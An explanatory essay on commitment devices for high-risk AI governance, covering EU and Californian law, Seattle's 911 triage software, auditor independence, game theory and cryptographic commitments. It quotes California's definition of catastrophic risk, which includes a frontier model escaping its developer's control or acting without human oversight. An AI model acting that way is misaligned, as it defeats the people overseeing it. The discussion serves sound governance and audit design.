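# Pre-commitment in the governance of high-risk AI: what a commitment device can and cannot guarantee

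## The parties, the rules and the cryptographic tools

Pre-commitment means fixing a rule before anyone knows the facts that will tempt someone to change it. A commitment device is an arrangement that removes a later option or penalises its use. A saver who picks an account with a penalty for early withdrawal is using one, and so is a firm that requires two directors to sign any large cheque. Organisations that build or run dangerous AI systems bind themselves in similar ways, by announcing which tests a system must pass, which uses are forbidden, who must approve a change and what records they will keep. Some of these arrangements rest on contracts and statutes, and others on cryptography, the mathematics of keeping secrets and detecting tampering.

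The organisation making the rule is usually the one that gains from relaxing it. A 2% limit on errors is easy to announce in January but much harder to keep in June, if the new version has just scored 2.2% and a customer is waiting for it.

### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Lawmakers and researchers use "high-risk AI" for two different things.

European law classifies an AI system as high-risk based on its intended use. The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, lists the sensitive uses in *Annex III* under eight headings, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and the courts. Point 5(d) covers systems meant to "evaluate and classify emergency calls" or to set priorities in dispatching police, firefighters and medical aid. The size of the model is irrelevant, so a small classifier trained on one city's calls qualifies.

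The European Commission has published worked examples of which systems are high-risk and which are not. Software that sorts calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency is high-risk. So is an assistant that listens in and helps a human call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency, even though the human still decides. Software that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords is not high-risk. The legal duties for dispatch systems have been postponed until December 2027, according to *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a post by the software vendor RAYVN.

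The other meaning concerns the chance that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, contributes to mass harm. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, defines both the models and the risk. In the text held by AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control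 of its developer or user. The EU AI Act has a similar category, "systemic risk", which its *Article 3* ties to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

A system can be high-risk in one sense but not the other. Suppose a dispatch system misranks calls for a year and sixty people die, each in a different home. The European list exists to prevent that kind of harm, but the Californian definition excludes it because the deaths do not come from one incident and misranking is not among the listed kinds. Conversely, the Californian definition covers the risk from a frontier model that could help someone make a pathogen, but the model is not on the European list until somebody intends it for a listed use. Dispatch software built on a frontier model can be high-risk in both senses.

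The distinction affects what an organisation can sensibly commit to. Dispatch errors are frequent enough to count, so an organisation can commit to a limit on their rate. Frontier developers can't measure catastrophes that have not happened, so they test for dangerous capabilities as a proxy. Each developer publishes a policy, called a safety framework, that sets out these tests and the safeguards that follow from the results. Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

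### Who is bound to whom

Four parties matter: the developer, who builds the AI system; the operator, who runs it and holds the keys that control it; the people it affects; and an outside checker, who examines whether the developer and the operator have kept their commitments.

These terms do not exactly match the statutory ones. In the EU AI Act, the developer is normally the "provider", and an organisation that uses a system under its own authority is a "deployer". The Act uses "operator" as an umbrella term for both, and for product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps how the duties of these actors connect. The narrower sense of "operator" is the useful one for commitments, because whoever holds the keys can change the system, whatever the law calls them.

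Promises are mostly made between parties with bargaining power. The developer owes duties to its customer under a contract, and both may owe duties to a regulator. The caller has usually agreed to nothing and can enforce very little. This weakens any promise that rests on contract alone, because the developer and customer can agree to waive it. If the developer wants to ship and the customer is short of staff, both may prefer the new version with the 2.2% miss rate, and callers have no say in that decision.

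Seattle's 911 service is a real example involving the same parties. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that software from Corti, a Danish company, analyses all of the city's 911 medical calls. Since December 2023 it has prompted Fire Department dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance at once. The department stresses that dispatchers have the final say and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Callers did not know about the software, though, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed out that they cannot opt out: "When you're calling 911, you're doing it because you have to." The city had not assessed the software under its own surveillance ordinance, and the department could not offer any figures on whether callers fared better or worse. In a 2024 Corti news release,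 the department's medical director credited the prompts with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line, but a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026.

In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's city government warned the department about bias and recommended, among other things, a plan for telling the public. Those recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls, went ignored* (2026). KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reported that the City Council was scrutinising the prompts by September 2026, nearly three years after they went live. Seattle is an early case but not an unusual one. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, put the share of American 911 centres that are using, piloting or evaluating AI at 42%, from a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals.

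So the checker's position matters as much as the checker's diligence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 by asking who controls and pays for the work:

- 0: the system or its operators review themselves.
- 1: a second team inside the same organisation and reporting line does the review.
- 2: a separate firm does it, and the audited organisation pays. Most third-party audits of algorithms are of this sort.
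- 3: a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access.

They also grade, on the same scale, how many components the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The audit as a whole gets the lowest of the three marks. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator scores zero if it uses the audited company's own model to review that company's own account of events. The scale is a proposal and its levels are partly a matter of judgement, but there is a good argument for using the lowest mark, because someone trying to cheat the audit needs only one weak point.

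Checkers also need access, and they often depend on the developer for it. Developers of systemic-risk models who sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of those models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### A company with four promises

Take an invented company that sells a system for ranking emergency calls. When a call comes in, the software converts speech to text, gives the call an urgency score and places it in the queue on a dispatcher's screen. An ambulance service pays for this. The company builds the model and also runs it on its own servers, which makes it developer and operator at once. Before the first release it makes four promises:

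1. It will not release a version that misses more than 2% of life-threatening calls on a fixed test.
2. It will never use the system to refuse anyone an ambulance.
3. It will require several people to approve any change to the system.
4. It will log every decision the system makes.

The promise about the test is an evaluation rule, which specifies the test the company will run, what result crosses the threshold, and what happens if it does. Say the test holds 5,000 recorded calls, of which doctors have judged 500 to be life-threatening, and a "miss" is any of those 500 that the system places below the top urgency band. The company may release a version with ten misses (2%) but not one with eleven (2.2%). After an eleventh miss, the company could plausibly argue for an exception, because a version whose true miss rate is exactly 2% would fail this test by chance about four times in ten.

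The promise about refusals is a use rule, which states what a deployed system may and may not do. How much it protects callers depends largely on what "refuse" means, even though the rule looks absolute. In 2022, before Seattle had any AI prompts, dispatchers sent a woman to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and never received care, although nobody had formally refused her anything. She was later found dead, and her estate is suing, Beekman reported.

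The approval promise concerns key custody, meaning who holds which secret keys and how many holders must act together. The logging promise concerns evidence. The other three promises depend on it, because if the record of decisions is missing or false, an outsider will struggle to show that the company broke any of them.

### Three cryptographic tools

A **hash function** turns any text, recording or file into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a string that starts 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that starts 185f8db3. Each string has 64 characters, however long the input. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 string; the best general method needs around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer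 could make. Nobody can calculate the input from the string either, but someone who can guess the input can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the strings.

The company could publish the 64-character hash of its file of 5,000 test calls. Anyone who later received the file could hash it again and would know if even one call had been swapped. Cruder checks miss many changes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a monitoring provider's data on 298 web pages whose hash had changed between two visits. 294 of those pages still had exactly the same length, so a check on length alone would have missed the change.

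A **private key** is a secret number paired with a public key that its owner can share with anyone. The two are mathematically related, but working out the private key from the public one is infeasible at the sizes used in practice. In a toy version of RSA, a long-established scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can calculate the private key. Real RSA keys commonly replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor such a number with existing computers.

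A **digital signature** is a number that only the holder of the private key can produce for a given document and that anyone with the public key can check. Suppose the hash of the company's release notice is 2. The signer raises 2 to the power of the private key, 7, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. To check it, a stranger raises 29 to the power of 3, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the hash. If somebody has since altered the notice so that its hash is 5, the numbers no longer agree and the stranger knows that the signature does not belong to this text. (Real schemes add padding and other safeguards.)

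All three tools have narrow limits. A hash does not show who made a file. A valid signature proves that someone used a particular key, but that person could be a thief with a copy of it. Neither tool guarantees that a document is true or complete. The monitoring provider had to set aside 82 of its 3,413 web addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. If so, a hash of the captured text could be correct but would be evidence only about the part that was read.

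### Predictions, promises, policies and devices

People often run four kinds of statement together when they talk about an AI company's "commitments". Applied to the 2% limit, they look like this:

- **Prediction:** "We expect the next version to miss fewer than 2% of life-threatening calls."
- **Promise:** "We will not release a version that misses more than 2%."
- **Policy:** "Our release procedure tells engineers to run the test and to hold back any version that misses more than 2%."
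- **Commitment device:** "The ambulance service's screens show rankings only from a version that carries two signatures, ours and that of a hospital doctor who has seen the test result."

A company whose prediction fails was mistaken, but it has not broken a promise. A promise creates an obligation, but the company can still release the bad version. Seattle's Fire Department made such a promise in 2026, when an assistant chief told Beekman that it would be open about its use of AI from then on. A policy gives staff a routine, which helps on ordinary days, but the managers who wrote it can usually rewrite it.

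With the device, the company cannot put the failing version in front of dispatchers unless the doctor signs. A device can also work through a financial penalty, such as a large sum that the company deposits with a bank on terms that pay it to the ambulance service if a failing version goes out. Either arrangement is weak if a practical detail leaves a way around it. If the company's own engineers can switch off the signature check on the screens, for example, the device binds the company no more than a policy would.

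Each of the company's four promises falls into one of three categories. An arrangement may make the promise impossible to break. If no arrangement can do that, one may still make a breach visible. That helps if somebody is watching and has the power to act, but detection comes too late for the caller whose ambulance did not arrive. If neither is possible, the public has only the company's word.

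## What makes a commitment device work

A company that puts money at risk, or lets a hospital doctor block its releases, limits its own options. Economists and political theorists have studied for about seventy years why anyone would want fewer options and when giving them up achieves anything.

### Gaining by giving up options

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the classic example, in which a man wants to buy a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. He can announce that he will not pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since he would still gain by paying $19,000. But suppose he first makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep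 the house.

The buyer can still pay more, but he no longer wants to, and the seller can see why. Schelling called this kind of tactic a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". He made the essay the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In one of his everyday examples, trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the driver. A customer likewise has no reason to bully a sales director who cannot release a new version of the dispatch software.

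Commitments also let a firm do business with parties who would otherwise refuse. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Lenders want to know that they can go to court, so a firm that nobody could sue would find few lenders. Similarly, an ambulance service may refuse to buy dispatch software from a company that can drop its safety limit whenever it likes.

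### Why a good plan stops being attractive

Even a planner with perfect self-control can have trouble keeping a promise. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there and would rather not pay for dams. If people believed it would never build dams, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build houses there, and army engineers then build the dams.

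The formal version has two periods. The government sets a policy in each, the public responds, and everyone agrees on how to measure the result. People's behaviour in period one depends partly on the policy they expect in period two, and a plan drawn up at the start can take that effect into account. By period two, people have already acted, so a government that chooses afresh treats their behaviour as fixed and ignores that effect. The two methods lead to the same policy only if expectations do not change early behaviour, or if early behaviour does not affect the result. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" when it is the best choice at each date, taking the past as given and assuming that the government will choose the same way in future. They find that the consistent policy is usually worse than the original plan.

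Their main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Say the natural rate is 5% and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. If unions and employers expect no inflation and the government delivers 4%, unemployment drops to 3%. But unions and employers who understand the government's motives will expect the 4% and set wages to match. When the government then delivers 4%, unemployment stays at 5%. A rule that forced the government to keep prices stable would have given the same unemployment without the inflation.

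In Kydland and Prescott's account, the problem arises because nothing makes the later policymaker consider how expectations of its choice affected earlier decisions. They stress that shortsightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker weighs the whole future correctly at every step.

The dispatch company can face the same problem. Suppose a contract is worth $30 million to the company if it always holds back failing versions, and $40 million if it releases one. Once the ambulance service has signed, retrained its staff and retired its old procedure, the company can gain the extra $10 million by releasing a failing version. A service that expects this will not sign, and the company gets nothing. If the company can bind itself in advance to holding back failing versions, it gets the $30 million.

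### Temptation and influence

The political theorist Jon Elster took his image of self-binding from Homer's Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards them. In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster separates several reasons why people might bind themselves. One is passion, because people who are angry, drunk or craving a drug do things they had resolved not to do. Another is the way people discount the future, or how much less they value a reward because it is delayed.

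Some psychologists think that people divide the value of a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1 per month, and a manager can release a flawed version of an AI system in June, for a benefit of 50, or a fixed version in August, for a benefit of 100. In January, the June release is five months away and feels worth 50/6, or about 8. The August release is seven months away and feels worth 100/8, or 12.5, so the manager plans to wait. By June, the flawed version feels worth the full 50 and the fixed one only 100/3, or about 33. The manager now wants to release the flawed version, although neither version has changed and the manager has learned nothing new. This reversal never happens under the standard economic assumption that value shrinks by the same proportion with each month of delay.

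Elster's remaining reason is strategic. People bind themselves to change what someone else does, as the house buyer did. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) again distinguishes strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. Someone who only fears temptation does not need an audience. Elster describes a single mother who is going to a party where there will be crack cocaine. She leaves her rent and food money with a friend and tells the friend not to return it before Monday, however much she begs. Nobody else has to know, whereas the house buyer's bet does him no good unless the seller knows about it.

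The two purposes also call for different tools. Elster lists three ways to bind oneself: make the act impossible, penalize it, or delay it. Delay helps against a sudden impulse, but he points out that it cannot solve a credibility problem. A thirty-day wait before the company can relax the 2% limit gives managers time to calm down, but it should not much reassure the ambulance service if the company will still want the $10 million on day thirty-one. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, adds another tool, avoiding learning that an option exists. For instance, the doctors who grade the test calls don't need to know which version the sales team is waiting for.

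Elster once described constitutions as societies binding themselves, but he later changed his mind about how far the Ulysses image applies to politics. Elster (2000, *Preface and Acknowledgments*) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that politicians only ever want to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his old view. One of his examples is the French constitution of 1791, which barred the king from keeping regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had threatened the assembly with troops two years earlier and had no part in writing the restriction. Similarly, a 51% majority that favours some property right and expects to lose its majority can bind its opponents by writing the right into a constitution that takes a two-thirds vote to amend. Self-binding does occur,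 as when Hungary's constitutional assembly of 1989–90 created a strong court that could strike down parliament's own laws.

Companies' commitments also bind people other than those who make them. A board that adopts the 2% limit is mostly binding the sales department and whoever sits on the board in five years. The limit can still be useful, and may even be stricter because the people who choose it won't have to work under it. But the people it binds have a reason to seek its repeal, so any assessment of the device should start with whether they can repeal it.

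### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the new version has failed the test by one call, and releasing it anyway would earn the company $10 million. The company thinks it has a 0.3 chance of being caught, in which case it would pay a penalty. On average, a release would cost it 0.3 times the penalty, so it will hold back only if that amount is more than $10 million. In general, the penalty must be larger than the gain divided by the chance of detection, which here is about $33 million.

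| Gain from breaking the rule | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.3 | $33.3 million |
| $10 million | 0.1 | $100 million |
| $10 million | 0.6 | $16.7 million |
| $5 million | 0.3 | $16.7 million |
| $20 million | 0.3 | $66.7 million |

Detection does not always lead to payment. If a court has a 50% chance of throwing out the penalty, the chance of paying falls to 0.15 and the penalty must exceed $66.7 million to deter the company. The company's wealth also matters. If it has only $25 million to lose, a larger penalty deters it no more than a $25 million one, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 0.4. But if a company that is caught must also hand back its gain, a penalty of just over $23.3 million is enough.

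False alarms make a commitment device more expensive for honest companies. Suppose a company that keeps the rule still has a 0.05 chance of paying the penalty by mistake, and breaking the rule raises that chance to 0.30. To outweigh a $10 million gain from breaking the rule, the penalty then has to exceed $40 million, so a company that keeps the rule expects to lose more than $2 million. A careful company might reasonably refuse those terms.

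Improving detection is often cheaper than increasing the penalty. If the company has to leave $33.3 million in a blocked account and could have earned 5% on it elsewhere, the deposit costs it about $1.7 million a year. Raising the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.6 halves the required deposit and saves roughly $830,000 a year, which would pay for a good deal of outside testing.

The gain is the hardest number to know, because the company has to set the penalty before the temptation arises. A deposit of $34 million is enough if releasing early would gain the company $10 million. If a rival announces a competing product in May and the gain rises to $20 million, the deposit is only about half as large as it needs to be.

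### Five conditions

A penalty of the right size still fails if the arrangement around it is weak. A commitment device has to meet five conditions, though one of them, an audience, is unnecessary if the device only guards against private temptation.

A commitment device has to make backing out later impossible, or at least very hard. Elster describes how Poland's parliament in the early 1990s could overturn the constitutional court's rulings with a two-thirds majority. An ordinary law set that threshold, and a simple majority could change the law, so the threshold gave the rulings no real protection. A policy on releasing AI models fails in the same way if managers can rewrite it.

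A commitment works only if the people it is meant to influence see it in time. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, where a signed offer is final. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they commit to different prices and there is no sale. Often a company has nothing to pledge but its reputation, which works as a penalty only if outsiders see what the company did as well as what it promised.

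The forbidden act also has to be well defined. "Proportionate contributions" has several meanings, so someone who has committed to them can evade the commitment, or an opponent can argue it away. Schelling noticed that vague limits are weakest at the moment of enforcement, when both sides may prefer to agree that nobody has exceeded them. The dispatch company's limit is a precise number, but unless the rule forbids it, somebody can ask the doctors to review a missed call and reclassify it as not life-threatening.

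A well-defined act can still be impossible to verify. Under a secret ballot, for example, the buyer of a vote cannot check how the seller voted. Schelling's answer is to tie the bargain to something visible, such as paying only if the candidate wins. But the win is only a stand-in for the vote, since the candidate can win even if the seller voted for someone else. The company's test is also a stand-in, because it counts misses on recordings, while callers care about misses on real calls.

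Observers must also be able to tell whether the penalty was imposed. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not fixed the base amounts, so no one could have told afterwards whether a country had lost anything. Schelling reports that the scheme "suffered from implausibility".

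Finally, the enforcer must not be the party that made the commitment. Elster writes that India's parliament regularly amended the constitution when the supreme court ruled against its laws. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks what could serve as Ulysses's ropes when a whole political community tries to bind itself. Elster's answer is almost nothing, because no outside body can hold a society to its commitments, apart from institutions such as the International Monetary Fund. A company is better placed, since it can turn to banks, customers, courts and regulators. A cocaine clinic in Denver used outside enforcers. Patients wrote letters confessing their drug use and agreed to random tests, and the clinic would post a patient's letter if a test found cocaine. One doctor's letter asked the state medical board to revoke his licence.

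An independent enforcer may still decide not to collect a penalty. If a $34 million penalty would bankrupt the only supplier of its dispatch software, the ambulance service will probably find a reason not to collect. Schelling recommended breaking a large threat into small ones, such as cutting foreign aid slightly for each small misuse of funds. This works if the gain also comes in small pieces. Suppose the failing version earns the supplier $10 million evenly over fifty weeks, and each week there is a 0.3 chance that someone catches it. A $670,000 penalty for each week in which someone does would, on average, outweigh the $200,000 weekly gain, and the service could collect it without bankrupting the supplier. If the whole $10 million arrives on the day of release, small penalties will not deter the supplier.

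### When observers can make mistakes

In practice, nobody observes a commitment perfectly. An auditor may check only a sample of the records, misread a log or write an ambiguous report. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slightly noisy observation can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

In an example with invented numbers, the company chooses between strict and lax testing, and the ambulance service then decides whether to buy. Strict testing costs the company $1 million, and a sale brings in $6 million. The service gains $2 million if it buys a strictly tested system and loses $2 million if it buys a laxly tested one.

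| | Service buys | Service declines |
|---|---|---|
| Strict testing | Company +5, service +2 | Company −1, service 0 |
| Lax testing | Company +6, service −2 | Company 0, service 0 |

If the service can see which kind of testing the company chose, it buys after strict testing and declines after lax testing. The company therefore tests strictly and earns $5 million. If the service can't see the choice, lax testing saves the company $1 million whatever the service does. The service therefore expects lax testing and declines, and both get nothing.

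Now suppose that the service sees an auditor's report that is wrong one time in a hundred. The only stable outcome in which each side follows a single fixed plan is then lax testing and no sale, just as if there were no auditor. If the service were sure that the company tested strictly, it would treat a bad report as one of the auditor's rare mistakes and buy anyway. Once the company realised this, it would stop testing strictly, and the service's belief would be wrong.

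The argument depends on the phrase "a single fixed plan". Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which the players randomise and the outcome is close to the one under perfect observation. According to Turocy's *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (2016), Bagwell had noticed this possibility himself. In the invented example, the company tests strictly 99% of the time. The service always buys after a good report and buys about 83% of the time after a bad one. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, and the company earns $4.99 million on average.

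The no-sale equilibrium still exists, so the mathematics alone does not determine which equilibrium people will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that one theory of how players choose between equilibria picks the favourable one. Laboratory evidence also leans towards the favourable equilibrium. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* used four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality, and found no support for his result among experienced players. Theorists have also found cases where commitment keeps its value. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that in almost all games with several leaders and followers, at least one outcome under perfect observation has a close counterpart when the noise is small. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation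 Is Endogenous*, studied contests in which the follower can pay for a clearer view of the leader's move, and found an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

Bagwell's result is therefore a weak reason to give up on commitments that outsiders see imperfectly, but his reasoning does suggest that a customer who always gives its supplier the benefit of the doubt removes the supplier's reason to behave well. In the favourable equilibrium, the company behaves well because the service sometimes walks away after a bad report, even though there is an even chance that the report is wrong.

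### Side agreements and renegotiation

A private deal can undo a public commitment. In Schelling's example, a house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Schelling noted that the seller can then offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third party refuses, the seller will accept $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing, so he should take the money. The bet only means that the seller bargains with the third party instead of the buyer.

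The dispatch company's deposit has the same flaw if the money would go to the ambulance service. Say the penalty is $34 million, the failing version is worth $10 million to the company, and the service also wants that version. The company can offer $4 million for a waiver. It keeps $6 million, the service gains $4 million it would not otherwise have had, and the callers bear the risk. Schelling suggested making bets with many people, so that negotiating with all of them would be impractical. The company's deposit could similarly go to many charities, none of which can waive the claim for the others.

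Because companies act through employees and agents, a company might also try to commit itself through how it pays them. For example, it could announce that its release manager will lose a year's salary if a failing version goes out. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) finds that a contract like this cannot work as a commitment if outsiders cannot see it. This result assumes that the company and the manager have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows a contract exists which solves the ordinary problems of getting the manager to do the job.

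The reasoning is close to Kydland and Prescott's. Outsiders cannot react to a contract they do not see, so the company can rewrite it without losing their trust. The company will write whatever contract suits it best given what outsiders already expect, and the manager will act as the company itself would have. A published contract is no better if the company can secretly replace it or cancel its effect with a side letter promising to refund the manager's lost salary.

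Katz thought that the two assumptions would usually fail in practice, leaving room for commitment. Katz showed that terms a company adopts purely to share risk or motivate its agent can also make the agent's commitment credible to outsiders. For example, a hospital might pay its doctors a fixed salary because they dislike risking their income. A doctor who signs off releases then gains nothing by approving one, and outsiders can believe this without reading the contract because the hospital has its own reasons for paying that way. A bonus scheme created to reassure the public deserves more suspicion.

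### Savers and smokers

Economists have tested commitment devices on people who wanted to save money or give up smoking. These experiments study how individuals deal with temptation, not how firms use commitments to influence others, but they are still some of the best evidence on what happens when people choose their own constraints.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to survey 1,777 current or former clients, then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that restricted access to their own savings. Of those, 202 (28.4%) opened one. After twelve months, average savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer than in the control group. That average includes people who turned the account down, so the effect on those who used it was presumably larger. Women whose survey answers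 showed patience about distant choices but impatience about immediate ones were more likely to open the account.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account in which to deposit money for six months. The smokers then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. The design satisfies most of the five conditions: the act is clear, a laboratory can verify it, and the smoker does not decide who gets the money.

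Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. Smokers in the offer group were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the six-month test than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer had no effect on people who declined it, it raised the pass rate among those who accepted by about 27 points. *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that 66% of those who accepted failed to quit. It also notes that some clients had frequent contact with deposit collectors, and that the trial could not separate the effect of those visits from the effect of the money.

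The most discouraging results come from people who set their own penalties. In *When Commitment Fails* (2018; final version published in 2020), John randomly offered low-income people a new account with regular instalments. Each client chose a savings plan and the penalty for falling behind on it. The experiment had 913 participants in the Philippines, according to an earlier version of the paper. The average effect on bank savings was large, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that the penalties they chose may have been too small to overcome their lack of self-control. Because a rising average can hide such losses, John urged researchers to look beyond averages in a blog post of the same title, written under the earlier surname Hofmann.

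A company that drafts its own penalty clause faces much the same problem as John's savers. In January it has to guess how tempting a release will be in June. If it guesses $5 million, a penalty of $17 million looks sufficient, but if the real figure turns out to be $10 million, the company will release the failing version and risk the penalty. Unlike the savers, who wanted the penalty to work, the company also has a motive to guess low, because it may only want customers to see that a penalty exists.

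## Cryptographic commitments: proving what was decided and when

A penalty for breaking the 2% limit works only if everyone can later agree on what the limit was. If the company keeps its test plan in a private file, it can edit the file in June and insist the limit was always 3%. Publishing the plan in January would prevent this, but the company may have good reasons to keep it private for a while. Engineers who know which calls are in the test can tune the software to them, and rivals bidding for the same contract would like to know how strict the company plans to be. A cryptographic commitment lets the company fix the plan in January and reveal it in June.

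### Committing and opening

A commitment scheme has two steps, commit and open. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write the commit step as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is a random string. The committer publishes com and keeps m and ρ secret. To open the commitment, it publishes m and ρ, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is com. The scheme must have two properties:

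- **Hiding:** com reveals nothing about m.
- **Binding:** nobody, including the committer, can feasibly open the same com to two different messages.

No scheme can guarantee both hiding and binding against someone with unlimited computing power. Perfect hiding requires com to be compatible with every possible message, but then a committer with unlimited computing power could find a random string that opens com to a different message. Every scheme therefore relies on the limits of real computers for at least one of the two properties, and the hash-based version relies on them for both.

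To commit to its test plan, the company writes the plan in a file that ends with the line "Maximum miss rate, in per cent: 2". In January it appends a random 64-character string and publishes the SHA-256 hash of the combined text. In June it publishes the file and the string. Anyone can then join them, hash the result and check whether it matches the January hash.

Without the random string, the hash might not hide the limit. Suppose a rival knows the company's standard template and therefore everything in the file except the limit, which is a whole percentage from 0 to 100. The rival can hash all 101 possible files on a laptop in far less than a second and see which hash matches. With the random string, the rival would also have to guess 64 random characters. The company needs a new string for each plan. If it reuses January's string for a second plan, opening the first commitment reveals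 the string, and the rival can then find the second limit with 101 trials.

The string also needs a fixed length. Otherwise, if the file ends in "2" and the string starts with "5", the company could later claim that the file ended in "25" and that the string was one character shorter. The joined text would be identical, and so would the hash. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) proved the general point for audit records from uses of AI such as clinical trials. If different records always give the hash function different inputs, anyone who makes one piece of evidence fit two records must have found a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash.

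A commitment therefore stays binding only while collisions are infeasible to find. With SHA-256, a dishonest committer, who can choose both texts, needs about 2^128 attempts to find a colliding pair, while an outside forger, who must match a text that is already fixed, needs about 2^256. Older hash functions have failed. Ars Technica's *Recent advances push Big Tech closer to the Q-Day danger zone* (2026) recounts how, around 2010, the Flame malware exploited a collision in MD5 to forge a certificate and pass off a malicious update as Microsoft's. With a similar attack on SHA-256, the company could prepare in January a strict plan and a lax plan with the same hash, then reveal whichever suited it in June. SHA-256 processes data in 64 steps, and the practical collision attacks that cryptographers had published by 2026 worked only on versions cut down to 35 steps.

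### Proving the date

A hash on the company's own website is weak evidence of when the company wrote the plan, because the company could post the hash in June and date it January. Someone outside the company needs to vouch for the date.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. Customers would have to reveal confidential documents to the service, storage would be expensive, and the service might lose or misdate a file. Sending only a hash keeps the documents private and reduces the storage needed. If the service then adds the date, signs the result and returns it, the customer can check it immediately and the service doesn't need to keep anything. But a dishonest service could still collude with a customer by signing a false date.

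Haber and Stornetta's first solution links each certificate to its neighbours. If the company makes request 812, its certificate contains the hash of its plan, the time, and details of request 811. Certificate 813 will contain the hash from request 812. The service also tells the company who made request 813, so a sceptic can ask that customer for the certificate and look for the company's hash in it. The service would have to insert a new plan's hash into certificates that other customers already hold to back-date the plan, and would need details of future requests to post-date it. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that the service could still invent a chain of fake customers longer than the sceptic would be willing to check. Mike Just later demonstrated a collusion attack on the scheme in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*.

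The other solution needs no central service. The document's hash determines which members of a large pool must sign and date it, so the choice is effectively random. If a tenth of the pool is dishonest and a stamp needs 20 signatures, a cheat would have to try about 10^20 hashes to find one that selected only dishonest members.

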